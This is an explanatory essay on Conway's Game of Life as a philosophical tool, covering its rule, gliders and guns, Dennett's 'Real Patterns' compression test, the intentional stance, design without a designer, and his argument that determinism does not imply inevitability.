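# Conway's Game of Life as a thinking tool about levels, design and agency

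## The rule of Life and the objects it produces

Conway's Game of Life, usually called Life, is a cellular automaton, a grid of square cells that are each on or off and change step by step under one fixed rule. The British mathematician John Horton Conway settled on the rule in 1970 after more than a year of trying others, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide public that October in his *Scientific American* column. It is hardly a game, because someone chooses which cells are on at the start and the rule determines everything after that. The grid can hold objects that travel, objects that destroy other objects and, given enough room, computers. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used Life from 1987 to 2013 in arguments about minds, design and free will, and writers on AI alignment, including Alex Flint, later used it to ask what an agent is.

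Dennett wanted a universe whose whole physics anyone could see. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes Life as a world with no hidden variables, where a person who knows the present state can work out the next one with certainty. Nobody can therefore attribute a surprising result in Life to something its physics has missed. Dennett later told the *New York Times*, in a comment that Scientific American quotes, that the higher-order patterns in Life arise with "no psionic fields, no morphic resonances, no élan vital, no dualism."

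### One generation by hand

Every cell has eight neighbours, four that share a side with it and four that touch it at a corner. Dennett states the rule in terms of how many of those neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell turns on or stays on. Otherwise, it turns off or stays off. All the cells update at once, and each update is one generation.

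In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett (1995) applies the rule to three cells in a line. In the window below, the line lies along the middle row, and each number shows how many of that cell's neighbours are on.

```
1  2  3  2  1
1  1  2  1  1     (the three middle cells of this row are on)
1  2  3  2  1
```

In a horizontal line of three on cells, the centre cell has two on neighbours and stays on. The two ends have one each and go off. The off cells directly above and below the centre have three each, so they come on. The off cells directly above and below the ends have two each, so they stay off. The line is now vertical, and the same rule turns it horizontal again at the next step. It alternates forever unless something else comes near. Dennett calls this pattern a flasher; most people who work with Life call it a blinker.

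Four cells in a square make a block. Each has the other three as neighbours, so it stays on. No cell outside the square touches more than two of them, so no new cells turn on. A long diagonal line shrinks from both ends until nothing is left. Each end cell has only one neighbour that is on, so it turns off, and the next cell becomes the end.

The numbers in the rule matter a good deal. Dennett invites the reader to raise the birth count from three to four and watch the worlds freeze or evaporate. This happens partly because a pattern can no longer grow beyond the smallest rectangle that contains all its on cells. A cell just outside that rectangle touches at most three cells inside it, so it can never come on, and no object can travel. Dennett adds that Conway knew of no other two-dimensional rule with all the properties he was looking for. This was the result of a search, and nobody has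 offered it as a theorem.

### Gliders, eaters and guns

With the birth count at three, things can travel. The glider has five cells, and these are its shapes over four generations:

```
gen 0      gen 1      gen 2      gen 3      gen 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
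```

In a glider, two cells go off and two come on at each tick. After two generations the pattern is a mirror image of itself, slightly displaced. After four it returns to its original shape, one cell further down and one further right, although no individual cell has moved. Richard Guy spotted the first glider in 1969 while Conway's group was tracking another small pattern by hand. Gliders often appear when a computer runs Life from a random grid.

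An eater is a stable pattern that survives a collision with a glider. The most common one has seven cells in the shape of a fish-hook. Dennett borrows his account of the collision from William Poundstone, whose book *The Recursive Universe* (1985) was his guide to Life. In this account, a bridge of on cells forms between the eater and the glider, then dies of overcrowding, along with part of each pattern. The eater grows back while the remains of the glider die out, and the whole process takes four generations. It works only if the glider arrives along the right path, and stray debris can disrupt it.

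Conway conjectured that no pattern with finitely many live cells could grow without limit, and offered fifty dollars for a proof or disproof. A team at MIT under Bill Gosper won the money in November 1970 with the glider gun, a pattern that stays in place and sends out a new glider every thirty generations.

Guns make computing possible by supplying streams of gliders, in which a glider in a given time slot can stand for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that meet at right angles in the right phase destroy each other. A gun's steady stream aimed across an input stream therefore acts as a NOT gate, because its gliders get through only where the input has a gap. Similar crossings give AND and OR gates, and with memory added, these parts are enough to build a universal computer, which can run any program given enough space and time.

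Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing pattern containing a universal computer would take about ten trillion cells, and that displaying it with cells a millimetre wide would require a screen three kilometres across. When Dennett wrote, such a pattern existed only on paper. In 2013 Dave Greene built a Life pattern that copies itself completely, including its instruction tape.

Universality also limits prediction. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so none can tell whether a given starting pattern in Life will ever produce a given target. Someone who knows the rule and the exact state of the grid may still have no better option than to run the pattern and wait. Conway complained to Dennett that people give up too soon, dismissing a pattern as barren after watching it for fifteen or twenty minutes and seeing nothing of interest.

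### A fixed future and many possible pasts

Dennett, using the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's wording, defines determinism as the thesis that there is at any instant exactly one physically possible future. Keil (2008), in *Determinism*, defines it as the doctrine that laws of nature and initial conditions uniquely fix the whole of world history. Life satisfies both definitions because the rule and a starting grid determine every later grid.

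The rule does not determine the previous grid, because different grids can produce the same next one. Book Excerptise's *Freedom Evolves*, a set of extracts from Dennett's 2003 book with a reader's comments, includes the example of the block. A block now may have been a block one generation ago, or any three of its four cells. In the second case, each of the three cells has two on neighbours and stays on, while the empty corner has three and comes on. There may also have been a lone cell far away, since a lone cell goes off and leaves no trace.

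An observer of Life can work out its future from its present state, but cannot recover its past unless somebody kept a record. This weakens a comparison Dennett liked to draw. In 1991 and again in 1995 he wrote that Life perfectly instantiates the determinism of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect so vast that the future, just like the past, would be present before its eyes.

### Three ways of predicting

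Dennett distinguished three stances a person can take to predict what a thing, such as a chess computer, will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the machine's physics. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett grants that one could trace the input energies through the machine until it typed out its move, but calls the job pointless and herculean. In practice, people reserve this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that the computer will do nothing because nobody has plugged it in. Taking the design stance means relying on what the machine's makers built it to do, without asking how its parts do it. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing beliefs and goals to the machine, such as wanting to win or having noticed the threat to its queen, and expecting the move that makes sense given those beliefs and goals.

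Predictions from the physical stance are always right in Life, which is true almost nowhere else, but they are slow to work out. Someone who takes the design stance can quickly predict that a glider will reach an eater and disappear, provided nothing gets in the way. The intentional stance becomes useful only when the grid holds something complex enough to ascribe goals to. To provide such a case, Dennett imagines a Life computer that plays chess in "Real Patterns".

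### Intuition pumps and their knobs

Dennett coined the phrase "intuition pump" in 1980 for a thought experiment designed to draw out an intuition. He was criticizing John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Dennett thought the story misleading but did not object to intuition pumps in general. In *Intuition Pumps*, he writes that the great and influential work in philosophy has been "technically full of holes but utterly memorable and vivid", and gives Plato's cave and Descartes's demon as examples.

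One can find the holes in a thought experiment by "turning the knobs", which means changing its details one at a time and checking whether it still produces the same intuition. If the intuition disappears when a seemingly irrelevant detail changes, that detail was producing it. Dennett got this advice from Douglas Hofstadter, as the Times Higher Education review *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking, by Daniel C. Dennett* notes.

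In 1980 Dennett held that an intuition pump is typically a tool for persuasion or teaching, not discovery. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, think this undersells his own method, since pumps that draw on science can correct the concepts people began with. Life supports their view better than most thought experiments would, because anyone can run it and find that their expectations were wrong. The glider gun, for example, refuted a conjecture that reflection had not settled. But a run of Life only establishes facts about Life. Extending those facts to brains or free will is still an analogy, which needs testing by varying the details of the thought experiment.

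Dennett took that step for several purposes. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he used Life briefly to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of risky prediction from the intentional stance. "Real Patterns" has a full introduction to Life and an argument that a pattern is real when it permits a description shorter than a list of every cell. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* he used Life to discuss design and whether a world with fruitful laws must have had a lawgiver. In *Freedom Evolves* (2003) he argued that things in a deterministic world can avoid harm. According to *MAR 10*, a page of Gonzaga University course notes on the chapter, it follows that determinism does not imply inevitability. *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013) includes Life among its tools for thinking about free will.

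In *The Game of Life*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) answers a question that the website Edge asked a number of thinkers: which scientific concept would improve everybody's cognitive toolkit? He replies that Life is better than any single concept because it generates many. He says an hour of play gives a person a feel for how complex patterns come out of simple rules, for the difference between laws of nature and initial conditions, and for supervenience, the relation in which higher-level facts cannot differ unless something at the lower level differs too. Play also shows how concepts form. The screen looks like chaos until the viewer has words such as "glider" and "gun", and then much of it makes sense. Bostrom offers no evidence that people carry these lessons over to chemistry or the mind. In the game, at least, the distinction between laws and initial conditions is hard to miss,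 because the player sets the initial conditions but cannot change the laws.

Arguments of this kind could tacitly depend on at least five features of Life. The most obvious is determinism. A programmer can relax it by letting cells flip at random now and then, and physicists have studied noisy versions of Life. Dennett's argument about avoidance requires determinism as a premise. The argument about patterns does not, because gliders would still be worth tracking if the noise were rare enough.

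Life has no hidden variables because its rule depends only on which cells are on. Dennett derives this full visibility from the grid's two dimensions, but they explain only why a person looking down on the grid can see every cell. *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), a memo in the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, proposed Life as a simplified model of the world as a whole, and McCarthy spent years on the question of how small a Life pattern could be and still learn the physics of its own world. Such a pattern could not look down on the grid, so it would have to infer the cells from its collisions with gliders and other objects. As of 1995, Dennett knew of no substantive published result on McCarthy's question.

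Life's bottom level is also discrete. Each cell is either on or off, so an observer can record the state of a finite pattern without error. The reader at Book Excerptise objects that Dennett neglects chaos, in which tiny measurement errors grow until prediction fails, even though the laws are deterministic. This doesn't happen in Life because there are no measurement errors to begin with. Its perfect predictability therefore depends on visibility and discreteness as well as determinism, and a deterministic world could lack the other two.

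A cellular automaton can resemble Life without losing information about its past. In 1987 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus described one called Critters, whose rule runs equally well in reverse. An argument that depends on erased history should therefore fail for Critters.

Bostrom points out that structures in Life are more fragile than trees or bacteria, since changing a single cell will often make a Life structure dissolve. He leaves open which features of Life's rule and of our physics account for the difference.

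## Levels of description and the reality of patterns

A glider travels across the grid although none of its cells moves. In 1991, Dennett used Life to ask whether such a pattern can be real, though he came to the question from psychology. His paper "Real Patterns" opens by asking whether people really have beliefs, or whether neuroscience will show that beliefs are figments of the imagination.

Dennett complained that most philosophers allowed only a yes or no answer to whether beliefs are real. He had tried to offer a middle position by comparing beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that physicists use in calculations but nobody could find by taking an object apart. Two critics objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith thought centres of gravity were useful fictions, and Fred Dretske thought they were plainly real. Dennett replied with the example of the centre of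 the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but useless. He therefore set aside the general question of whether abstract objects exist and used a case much simpler than a mind to work out what makes some of them worth taking seriously.

### The bar code test

Dennett had a computer print six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so each frame has five black bars. He calls this pattern bar code. The computer also added random errors, very few in one frame and so many in another that the bars vanished.

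To decide whether bar code is really present in a frame, Dennett asks how many bits it would take to send the frame. The crudest method is the bit map, which reports every dot and takes 900 bits whatever the picture. If the frame has few errors, the sender can use fewer bits by giving the recipe for bar code and listing the dots that break it. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description appreciably shorter than itself. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the frame is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

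Dennett requires a code to work for every possible frame, which rules out naming the frames A to F and sending a single letter. There are 2^900 possible frames, so a code that can identify any of them needs as many bits as the bit map. Most frames have no pattern at all, because there are far fewer short descriptions than frames. Fewer than one frame in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than its bit map.

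Dennett gives no figures for the savings, which depend a good deal on how one lists the errors. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the nine errors at 1% noise takes about 90 bits. At 10% noise there are 90 errors, and listing them takes about 900 bits, which saves the sender nothing. Yet Dennett counts frames with 25% noise as bar code.

The list is wasteful because it puts the errors in an order, which the receiver does not need. With ninety errors, the order alone takes up about 460 bits. An ideal code would number all the possible sets of errors and send only the number of the right set. If a share p of the dots is wrong, this costs about 900 × H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy:

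H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Noise | Errors | Bits to list each error | Bits with an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

The recipe for the bars adds a little to each total, so bar code at 25% noise passes the test by less than 170 bits. At 50% noise, the description is slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett says it should be.

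Dennett only half acknowledges a difficulty with the noisiest frame. He generated its errors with a short subroutine whose output merely looks random, and he notes that anyone who had the subroutine could regenerate the whole series. The program that printed the frame may therefore be a short description of it. Read literally, the test would then imply that the frame contains a real pattern that nobody can see, although Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition something an observer could in principle recognize.

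A pattern can be present in the data without a particular observer noticing it. If someone rewrites a noisy frame as hexadecimal digits, one for each group of four dots, the data stay the same but the bars are no longer visible, because groups of four do not line up with runs of ten. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares.

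### From cells to a chess player

A Life grid is also a frame of dots, but it changes. At the level of cells, nothing moves. One level up, a glider crosses the grid, and when an eater destroys it, there is one glider fewer. Dennett asks whether the glider's motion is real or only apparent, since dots flashing on a screen are a textbook case of apparent motion. He adds that even someone who insists that only patterns of cell states move must still say whether those patterns are real.

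Laws about higher-level patterns are less certain than the rule for cells, which has no exceptions. A law about gliders needs a "usually" or a "provided nothing encroaches". In Life one can count exactly how much that proviso excludes. A glider depends on its five on cells and on the off cells that touch them. Just outside those off cells lie 24 more cells, which can be on or off in 16,777,216 combinations. Apart from rotations and reflections, a glider alternates between two shapes. One shape is still a glider a generation later in 72,440 of those combinations, or 0.43%, and the other in 22,496, or 0.13%.

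A glider that survives often does not continue as before. For the sturdier shape, only 8,320 combinations leave the glider exactly as it would have been in empty space, and more than half of the ones it survives send it back the way it came. If the rest of the grid is empty, only 2,241 of the original 72,440 combinations still leave a glider after ten generations. Beer et al. (2024) derive such exceptions to the glider law from the glider's own organization, starting from a graph of which cell updates depend on which others.

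These percentages make gliders seem very fragile because they treat every combination as equally likely. A random grid soon settles into thinly scattered ash, and a glider can cross a lot of empty space unharmed. The glider law therefore usually holds in sparse regions, though it usually fails in crowded ones.

At higher levels of description, prediction can take vastly less work. Dennett imagines a Life computer of about 10^13 cells that plays chess against itself. A viewer who didn't know what it was would learn almost nothing from watching the dots. A viewer who guessed that it was a computer could work out which streams of gliders stood for which symbols, then use its program to predict its next state without tracking individual gliders. If the viewer also guessed that it was playing chess, they could ignore the program too. They could look at the position, decide that White's best move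 was to take the queen with the rook, and predict the gliders that encode that move.

Dennett compares this with following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations, or roughly 10^18 cell updates. The shortcut can fail in new ways. Debris might break the machine mid-game, which would upset both predictions based on its program and predictions that it will choose the best move. The program might also play badly, in which case a viewer could foresee the blunder by working from the program but not by looking for the best move. Dennett thinks people rely on the same kind of shortcut to predict one another. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick flies at him, but nobody could do it by tracing photons from the brick to his eye and signals along his nerves.

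### Rival patterns

A predictor may want speed as well as accuracy. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts from a simple bar-code pattern and is wrong a quarter of the time, while Brown has found some order in what Jones takes for noise and is wrong only 5% of the time. At even odds and a dollar a bet, Jones makes $50 from every hundred bets and Brown makes $90. But if Brown's calculations take twice as long, Jones can place two hundred bets in the same time and make $100. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones earns more by using it.

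Brown's pattern in this case is a refinement of Jones's. In Dennett's more contentious example, their accounts of a woman called Ella conflict. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Brown wins that bet, but Jones may have won others, such as whether she would order the steak or the lobster. If their long-run records are equally good, and neither can learn anything from the failures, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right about her real beliefs. A prediction from physics could have settled the bet in advance, but it would not have used the concept of belief. Dennett still thinks an interpreter who has to claim that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates has got her wrong.

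Dennett uses these cases to place his own position, which he calls mild realism, among those of four other philosophers. Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the brain contains matching structures, written in an inner language of thought. Donald Davidson looked for the pattern in behaviour, as Dennett does, but thought that two good interpretations of a person differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do. That cannot be true of Jones and Brown. Richard Rorty held that the pattern depends on the observer. Dennett objects that nobody has grown rich by betting on astrology, though some have by selling it, whereas everyone bets successfully on other people's beliefs. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a better pattern and make talk of beliefs obsolete. Dennett calls this a hunch, since a more accurate pattern may be far too laborious to use.

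Dennett also uses a second set of frames against Fodor. The computer scattered black dots thickly around five points along the rows and thinly between them, so that there were no edges. It then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical strip and gave all three the majority colour. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, though nothing in the process specified a bar. Dennett suggests that orderly beliefs could likewise emerge from a brain that contains no orderly list of them, with the separate words of language giving them distinct boundaries.

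Some readers of a draft took him to mean that beliefs have no causal power. He replied that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign reliably produces the belief that lunch is free in more passers-by in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of its lettering does. By the same reasoning, it is correct to say that an eater destroyed a glider, because the glider would have flown on without the eater.

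### Is compression the right test?

Dennett never answered most of the later criticism, so his replies have to be inferred from his earlier writing. Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited a volume on the paper, recalls in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026) that Dennett planned a short response to each chapter but died before the book appeared.

Millhouse's own criticism, in *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), is that the way data scientists work undermines the step from saying that high-level models are simple to saying that they are compressed versions of low-level data. Life gives a separate reason to doubt that step. Because its rule is deterministic, the starting grid and the rule together already describe the grid's entire history. Talk of gliders may shorten the description of the starting grid, but it cannot shorten the later history,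 which needs no description of its own. The prediction "White will take the queen" does not even describe the cells. It saves work, which Chaitin's measure does not include because it is based on a program's length, not its running time.

Dennett could reply that he never insisted on exact copies. He allows that a person may want a description to include every error in a frame, only the error rate, or only the bars, and he says throughout that the value of predictions must be weighed against the calculation they take. This reply is fair, but it means that the number of bits saved is only part of what makes a pattern worth believing in.

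In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) instead relies mainly on usefulness, so that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. Light then counts as a travelling pattern in the electromagnetic field, much as a glider is one in the cells of Life. But Wallace also asks what the word "real" adds, since calling a pattern real doesn't change what a physicist does with it. Dennett would have to answer by comparison, because he wanted to show that beliefs are about as real as electrons or centres of gravity, and he left others to decide whether that was realism.

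Another worry is that a determined person can find chess anywhere. Someone could record the grid every ten generations as a glider crosses a field of ash, then assign each recorded grid the next move of a famous game. Under that assignment, the ash "plays" the game. Millhouse told the Santa Fe Institute, where he was a fellow, that people are quick to read patterns into a system where they may not be real. As the website Geometry Matters summarizes his remedy, a pattern is less likely to be real the more complex the interpretation it needs. The table for the ash needs a new entry for every move, whereas one short scheme would cover every game the real chess computer played. Dennett had already made much of this point in his remark about naming the frames, which was that a code must be general and that its length counts.

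Two chess programs that choose the same moves by different methods are a harder case for Dennett's test. A description of the moves fits both equally well, so a viewer cannot tell from it which program is running. Dennett was willing to accept results like this. He had earlier described two people who agree exactly on what a device will do but take it for different Turing machines, and who therefore disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He wrote of which machine it really is, "This question has no answer." In Life, however, a viewer can watch the inside of the computer as well as its moves, and a full record of the inside would usually fit one program better than the other. Dennett's test can use that record only after somebody has decided which gliders count as the computer's internal states.

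Some philosophers doubt that any test could exclude the unwanted patterns. *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2022) argues that no criterion separates the patterns that correspond to structures in the world from the rest, and that the world must therefore have every possible structure. Dennett would presumably reply that bettors could not profit from most of those patterns. Andersen (2024), in *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, thinks that critics who invent perverse examples have misunderstood the definition, which was never meant to rule particular cases in or out.

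### The observer's share

Chaitin's measure also has a practical drawback, because no program can compute it for every string. Finding a short description proves that a pattern exists, but there may still be a pattern when the search fails. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that a brain must therefore use a different measure, and proposes the length of a model plus the length of a description of its errors.

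His example is the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10, which makes it shorter than both the first model and the 16 bits needed to copy out the string. These totals leave out the instruction to repeat and count only one bit per error. Specifying where an error lies in a string of sixteen digits takes four bits, which would raise the second model's total to 16, the same as copying. A better model was available, since the string is exactly 01101110 twice, which takes 8 bits with no errors, but a learner of this kind can only choose among the models it has tried.

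Gładziejewski argues more broadly that perception works in roughly this way. The brain predicts its sensory input, registers the errors and revises its model, and the objects of everyday life are patterns it has extracted. Such a model describes structure in the sensory data, so it could be right about that structure even if the person were living in a simulation. Dennett could accept this as an account of how people come to see gliders or beliefs. He would have more trouble accepting that the patterns belong only to the data a mind receives, since he thought other creatures might perceive patterns that had been there all along, invisible to us.

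In the LessWrong post *Puzzles for Physicalists*, Jessica Taylor argues that a description of the physical world from no particular standpoint cannot account for reference, the way words pick things out. A commenter replied by imagining intelligent creatures that have evolved in a Life world, where they talk about their surroundings and make decisions. An outside observer could explain all of this as mechanism, and would know the creatures were confused if they claimed that their words or choices needed anything more. The commenter asked why people should think they are any different.

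Taylor replied that the watcher starts with only a grid of on and off cells at each generation, without any creatures or references. To find them, the watcher has to take ideas of agents and words from ordinary life, propose a mapping from those ideas to the cells, and judge how well it fits.

Dennett had said something similar about his chess player. A viewer without the right hypothesis could make no sense of the dots, and he compared that viewer to a cryptographer with a new piece of ciphertext. He would insist that the pattern was there before anyone guessed it and that successful predictions show the guess was good. But he had stipulated that his ten trillion cells were playing chess. Someone who found them unlabelled would have to guess where the player began and ended before making any predictions, and Dennett's test can evaluate that guess only after someone has made it.

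## Design and avoidance in a deterministic world

Dennett could stipulate that his ten trillion cells were playing chess because he imagined somebody outside the grid building them to do it. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, he asks how much of a designer's work a mindless process could take over, and he begins with the laws themselves.

### Conway as lawgiver

Someone who accepts that evolution designed the animals can still credit God with choosing the laws of physics, which seem remarkably well suited to life. Dennett tests this fallback position on Life because everybody knows that Conway chose its law. Conway wanted a rule that let patterns grow without exploding, and move and change while keeping their identity.

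Dennett imagines self-reproducing computers in the Life world discussing where their physics came from. If they argued that the rule had to exist because they exist, they would be making a logical mistake, since Conway might never have devised it. If they concluded that a wise lawgiver had chosen the rule, they would be right, but they would have jumped to that conclusion, because an elegant law does not logically require an author.

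The history of Life also makes the lawgiver look less grand. Conway relied on engineering to choose the rule. He and his students kept trying to make interesting things, and he used their failures to decide which rules to drop. He also found the rule more than he created it, since another mathematician could have hit on the same one. Dennett thinks this makes it a job for a Newton rather than a Shakespeare, and he renames the lawgiver a "Lawfinder".

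A mindless process might search through possible laws, and Dennett offers two candidates. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed that black holes produce new universes with slightly altered constants, so that universes rich in black holes leave the most offspring. David Hume had imagined matter shuffling through every arrangement over an eternity, with no selection. Dennett endorses neither, and he complains that Smolin's theory is hard to test until somebody says which changes to the constants count as small. He only wants an answer to the question "What else but God could explain it?" Both candidates assume that there is already something to vary or shuffle. Conway's rule produced no gliders until somebody ran it, and neither candidate explains why any universe is running.

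Designed things are also hard to distinguish from merely orderly ones inside the grid. Nobody designed the glider, but Conway's group did design the tape reader they planned to build from gliders and other parts, and both follow strictly from the rule and the starting cells. Dennett sees only a difference of degree, like that between a natural slab of slate and a sawn plank. A self-reproducing pattern is far towards the designed end because it needs too many parts to come together by chance, though nobody had proved the minimum number.

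### How people found the devices

Life's hobbyists have left an unusually complete record of their design work. Stephen Wolfram (2025) uses it in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century* to compare two ways of getting a new device: constructing it from known parts, or having a computer search through patterns until it finds one that works. The first glider gun combined elements of both. A pattern called the queen bee appeared 785 generations into the run of a five-cell pattern. People found that blocks at either end would make it shuttle back and forth, and then that two queen bees together would produce gliders.

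Wolfram can often tell from a pattern whether it was constructed or found by search. He works out which groups of cells operate independently at each step and which later groups they influence. Constructed devices consist of familiar pieces that seldom interact. Devices found by search are often smaller, and many can't be divided into parts that anyone can explain separately. The eater is the most reused part, although it rarely appears when a random grid is left to run.

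Wolfram also tried blind variation. Starting from a random 16 × 16 pattern, he changed cells at random and kept the changes that made the pattern take longer to die out. Lifetimes rose in occasional jumps, and the resulting patterns had no readily identifiable parts or mechanism. So selection can fit a Life pattern to a purpose without anybody understanding how it works. But Wolfram chose the purpose and did the selecting, and his patterns neither reproduced nor competed.

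All of these devices had designers outside the grid, even those found by search, because a person decided what to search for. The rest of Dennett's case depends on evolution, which would need patterns that copy themselves with occasional errors, in surroundings where some variants last longer than others. He suggests letting self-reproducers compete, but admits in *Freedom Evolves* that this may not work. The world would have to be noisy enough for open-ended evolution and quiet enough for the working parts to survive. He writes "Nobody knows" about whether a two-dimensional world can be both, a remark that Brincker (2015) quotes in *Evolution Beyond Determinism*.

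### Guarding a block

The second chapter of *Freedom Evolves* first discusses avoidance by designers, and only later avoidance within the grid. *On Daniel Dennett's Freedom Evolves* (2011), a reader's summary, describes the first stage, in which people who build things in Life try to protect them, for example by placing blocks where they might intercept gliders. An eater protects better than a block. In the grid below, a glider at the top left is moving down and right towards a block.

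```
. # . . . . . . . . .
. . # . . . . . . . .
# # # . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . # # . . . . . .
. . . # . . . . . . .     (the seven cells in the
. . . . # # # . . . .      middle are the eater)
. . . . . . # . . . .
. . . . . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . . # #
. . . . . . . . . # #
```

Without the eater, the glider would hit the block, and the grid would be empty by generation 26. Instead, the eater destroys the glider and returns to its original shape after four generations, so it can destroy another glider on the same path.

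The eater has to be placed exactly. If it stood one column further right, it and the glider would destroy each other within eight generations, and the next glider would destroy the block.

The person who placed the eater foresaw the glider, so it would be odd to say that the eater itself avoided anything. It cannot register a glider before contact, and it would sit in the same place if no glider were coming. Dennett then imagines a pattern that does some of the foreseeing itself, by detecting signs of trouble and responding in time.

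### Outrunning a glider

Such a pattern is much harder to build, partly because warnings in Life travel slowly. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per generation, which Life enthusiasts call the speed of light. A glider moves diagonally at a quarter of this speed, but in empty space nothing can overtake it on its own path, so a warning sent after it along that path cannot arrive first.

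The proof starts with a diagonal line from lower left to upper right, placed so that every on cell is on the line or above and to the left of it. A cell on the next diagonal has only three neighbours on or behind this line, so it comes on only if all three are on. To gain a second diagonal in the very next generation, the pattern would need two cells on the new line to come on while the cell between them, on the old line, stayed on. But the cells needed to switch on those two would give the cell between them four on neighbours, and it would die of overcrowding. A pattern can therefore gain at most one diagonal every two generations. Moving one cell down and one cell right means gaining two diagonals, which takes at least four generations, and the glider takes exactly four. A detour is no faster because it has to cross the same diagonals.

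The proof applies only when the space ahead is empty. A designer can exceed the limit by laying down a line of cells in advance for the signal to travel along. In 2003 Jason Summers built the telegraph, which sends signals at the speed of light along a chain of small stable patterns. Suppose a sensor is forty cells up the diagonal from the thing it protects. A glider takes 160 generations to cover that distance. A light-speed signal travelling forty columns and then forty rows would take at least 80, leaving up to 80 generations to respond.

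Sensing is also awkward because Life has no equivalent of light bouncing off a distant object. A sensor has to interact with a glider to detect it, and an eater in the same position would usually be more useful. Warnings are worthwhile only when the threat is too much for a single eater, such as a burst of gliders on several paths. The machine would also need a way to choose a response, and it would have to survive any surrounding ash. The rule doesn't forbid such a machine, and since Life can hold a universal computer, the machine's choices could in principle be as sophisticated as any program allows.

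In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, an interview with Reason, Dennett grades avoiders using a distinction from the AI theorist Gary Drescher. A situation-action machine follows a list of rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A choice machine works out what each possible action would lead to and picks the one whose outcome it values most. Dennett calls both machines but thinks the second is much freer.

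### The argument from avoidance

With avoiders in the grid, Dennett can argue against what he calls the bad habit of treating determinism and inevitability as one thing. His argument runs:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds, avoiders avoid some things.
3. Whatever an avoider avoids is avoidable.
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
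5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

One example can refute a general claim, so the example need not resemble our world. The avoider need not have evolved either, since a hand-built one would do for the first step. Dennett needs evolution for a further claim, that avoiders arose and multiplied on Earth without a designer. As the philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003) summarizes Dennett's account in a review, simple organisms give rise to creatures that can think about future threats and make choices to escape them, which gives those creatures an obvious advantage.

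The argument depends mostly on its third step, even though that step looks like a truism. In the grid above, the rule and the starting cells determined from the start that the glider would never reach the block. The same would be true if a machine had computed the glider's path and stopped it. A critic can say that the collision was never going to happen, so there was nothing to avoid.

Dennett's answer depends on what "going to" means. He told Reason that a baseball thrown at your head was going to hit you until you saw it and ducked. The phrase describes what would have happened if you hadn't responded. In Life this has an exact meaning, because we can delete the guard from the starting grid, run it again, and see that the block is gone by generation 26. Dennett also separates determinism from fatalism, the view that something will happen whatever you do. In a deterministic world, what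 happens depends on what you do, even though your actions have causes too.

Dennett must mean that an avoider prevents something that would have happened in a slightly different world. In that sense of "avoidable", the third step is true and the conclusion follows. He cannot mean that anyone avoids an event that is actually in the future, because he had already written in *Elbow Room* (1984), in a passage Brincker quotes, that "the future is unavoidable – on anyone's account", whether or not determinism is true. Critics of determinism usually use "avoidable" differently, to mean that an agent in exactly this situation, with exactly this past, could either have let the harm happen or have prevented it.

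### Could the avoider have done otherwise?

Fischer thinks this second sense is the natural one. When people think of several paths as open to them, he argues, they picture each path as an extension of the actual past under the actual laws. A benefit on some path matters to a decision only if the person can reach it from the actual present. By this standard, a Life grid never has more than one open path. The avoider could have acted differently only if the grid had already been different, and under the rule every earlier generation would have had to be different too. Fischer finds the idea that each option comes with its own past "as unintuitive as it is unlovely".

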